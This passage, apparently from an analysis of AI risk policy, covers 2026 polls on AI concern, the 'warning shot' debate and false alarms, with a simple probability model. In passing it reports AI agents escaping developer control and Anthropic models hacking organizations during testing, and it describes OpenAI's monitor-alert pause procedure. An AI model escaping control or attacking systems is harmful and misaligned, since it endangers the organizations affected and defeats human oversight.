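The share of Americans who think AI is moving too fast was almost the same in September as in February. But Pew recorded many people as unsure in February, and the September poll recorded hardly any. Among those who gave Pew an opinion, 75 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly, so concern may even have fallen. The two polls used different panels and wording, so a modest change in either direction is possible, but there is no sign that the break-ins alarmed many people who had been calm before.

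Part of the explanation may be that Americans were already worried and that politics now affects their answers. In late May, YouGov (2026) found that 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the September poll, only about half of Republicans said it was developing too fast, compared with three-quarters of Democrats. By then, President Trump had opposed a slowdown, saying it would benefit China.

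The Annenberg surveys show how much nearness matters to public opinion. Between the two surveys, opposition to new data centres "in your area" rose from 49 to 61 percent, while the share who wanted more regulation barely changed. People also worried about everyday harms. In the summer survey, 69 percent expected AI to be bad for privacy, 61 percent for children's safety online and 58 percent for jobs.

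Fear of losing control of AI is nonetheless common. About eight in ten people in the September poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Respondents could rate every goal as important, but only about half rated promoting innovation that highly, so they did make distinctions. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they wanted to slow AI development, not stop it. That poll came out within a week of Amodei's first essay on pacing AI, so the effect of the incidents is hard to separate from that of the industry's own warnings.

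### The dispute over warning shots

People who work on AI risk use "warning shot" to mean a smaller disaster that prompts action in time to prevent a larger one. OpenAI used the term for the Hugging Face incident, describing it as a warning "for us and for the world". Some people are counting on such events to prompt action. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* argues that people tend not to act on a known risk until they get a tangible sign of it, like a bad blood test. In Kingdon's terms, a warning shot would open a policy window, and advocates should have their proposals ready.

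Amodei's change of position is good evidence for this view. *Preparing for a warning shot* quotes him saying earlier that much stronger measures would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger". The escape of OpenAI's agents was only one of the reasons he gave for a slowdown in September 2026, but it seems to have helped persuade him, or at least helped him persuade others.

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, rejects the idea that a disaster will make people realise the campaigners were right and do what they suggest. In *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry* (2025), she calls the hope for such warning shots a fantasy of "easy, free support". A comment under her essay quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who argued in 2023, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved alarmingly, that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition,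 nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so anyone can call it a minor bug.

The events of July 2026 support Branwen's argument. OpenAI called its incident a warning shot, while Anthropic judged its own to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning a failure in the model's aims and values. The details of the two cases differed, and Anthropic's judgment may well be right. But within a month, the public received two different interpretations of fairly similar events, both from companies with reputations to protect.

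People may also blame the wrong thing. If criminals used AI to shut down a hospital, most people would blame the criminals rather than the AI, and the government might respond with longer prison sentences. By contrast, the Chernobyl accident of 1986 reduced trust in nuclear power around the world, although much of the fault lay with an unusually dangerous Soviet reactor and the secrecy around its flaws.

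Others fear that warnings will become routine. *Will there be warning shots?*, a companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls this the "Lemoine effect", after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who claimed in 2022 that a chatbot was sentient. Most experts dismissed the claim, and the worry is that people who have dismissed an early alarm will also dismiss later and better ones. There are already signs of this. Less than seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, a Commission spokesman said of the German website that it was "not the first time" people had lost control of AI agents, though he added that he took the matter very seriously.

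The last objection is that a clear warning will come too late or not at all. According to the same page, an AI system able to kill everyone would not make clumsy mistakes beforehand, so visible disasters will come from weaker systems and people will learn little from them about stronger ones. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* looks at AI-caused pandemics, military uses and attacks on critical infrastructure. The paper considers it quite plausible that no warning shot will produce an adequate response, and concludes that governments should act without waiting for one.

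A simple model shows where the two sides differ. Suppose that smaller AI disasters happen at an average rate of $w$ a year and catastrophes at a rate of $c$, independently of each other. A share $q$ of the smaller disasters provoke an adequate response, which takes $T$ years to come into effect. The chance that a useful warning arrives in time is

$$P = \frac{qw}{qw + c}\,e^{-cT}$$

The fraction is the chance that a useful warning comes before the first catastrophe, and the second term is the chance that no catastrophe happens while the response is under way. For illustration, suppose a smaller disaster happens every five years on average and a catastrophe every fifty, and let $T$ be four years, the time between SARS and the new health regulations coming into force. If every smaller disaster provokes an adequate response, $P$ is 84 percent. If only one in ten does, $P$ falls to 46 percent.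 If every smaller disaster provokes an adequate response but smaller disasters and catastrophes both happen ten times as often, $P$ is 41 percent, because a catastrophe is more likely during the four years the response takes.

Elmore and Branwen in effect argue that $q$ is low, and advocates can raise it by explaining the danger beforehand and having proposals ready. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that smaller disasters will come first, and would object that the simple model is too hopeful because $c$ rises as AI improves. Better preparation does little about a rising $c$, but faster rules would help, since reducing $T$ matters most when $c$ is large.

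A warning can also help engineers without changing anyone's mind, as aircraft accidents do. OpenAI used the July incident to build a new test for attacks on infrastructure and to check which monitors would have caught them. Neither step required Congress to act. However, companies can learn from one another's accidents only if they publish what happened, and in this case both companies did so voluntarily.

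### False alarms

Anyone who treats each incident as a warning shot will sometimes be wrong, as happened on a small scale with GPT-2, an early program for writing text. OpenAI withheld the full version in February 2019 because it feared misuse, then released it that November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. The delay did little harm, but critics have brought it up ever since when a company says a model is too dangerous to release.

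The reporting of the July incidents carried a similar risk. An Associated Press story, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026), set Anthropic's disclosure beside OpenAI's "rogue models". Someone who heard that Claude had gone rogue, and later learned that Anthropic had wrongly told Claude it was in a simulation, might reasonably feel misled. *Preparing for a warning shot* mentions that some people already think AI companies have exaggerated signs of misalignment. The British cyber agency was more careful when it said the autumn attacks were not novel, and people are more likely to believe it if it later reports something worse.

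A false alarm about AI could be harder to recognise than the swine flu false alarm. Researchers were later able to work out that the Fort Dix virus was never likely to cause a pandemic. If a government blocks an AI model and nothing happens, its supporters will say that the block worked, and its opponents will say that the danger was imaginary. The dispute may be settled when a rival releases an equally capable model a few months later. If that model does no harm, the government will look foolish, even if blocking the first one was a reasonable precaution.

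The damage from a false alarm would depend on how much the government had asked of people, as it did with Reston and swine flu. A long halt to AI development would be more like the swine flu programme, because investors and users would lose a great deal. If the halt came to look unnecessary, a second one could be politically impossible.

OpenAI's new internal procedure is closer to the response to Reston. When a monitor raises the most severe alert, staff have 30 minutes to confirm that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule will sometimes stop harmless work, but a short pause inside one company does the public no harm.
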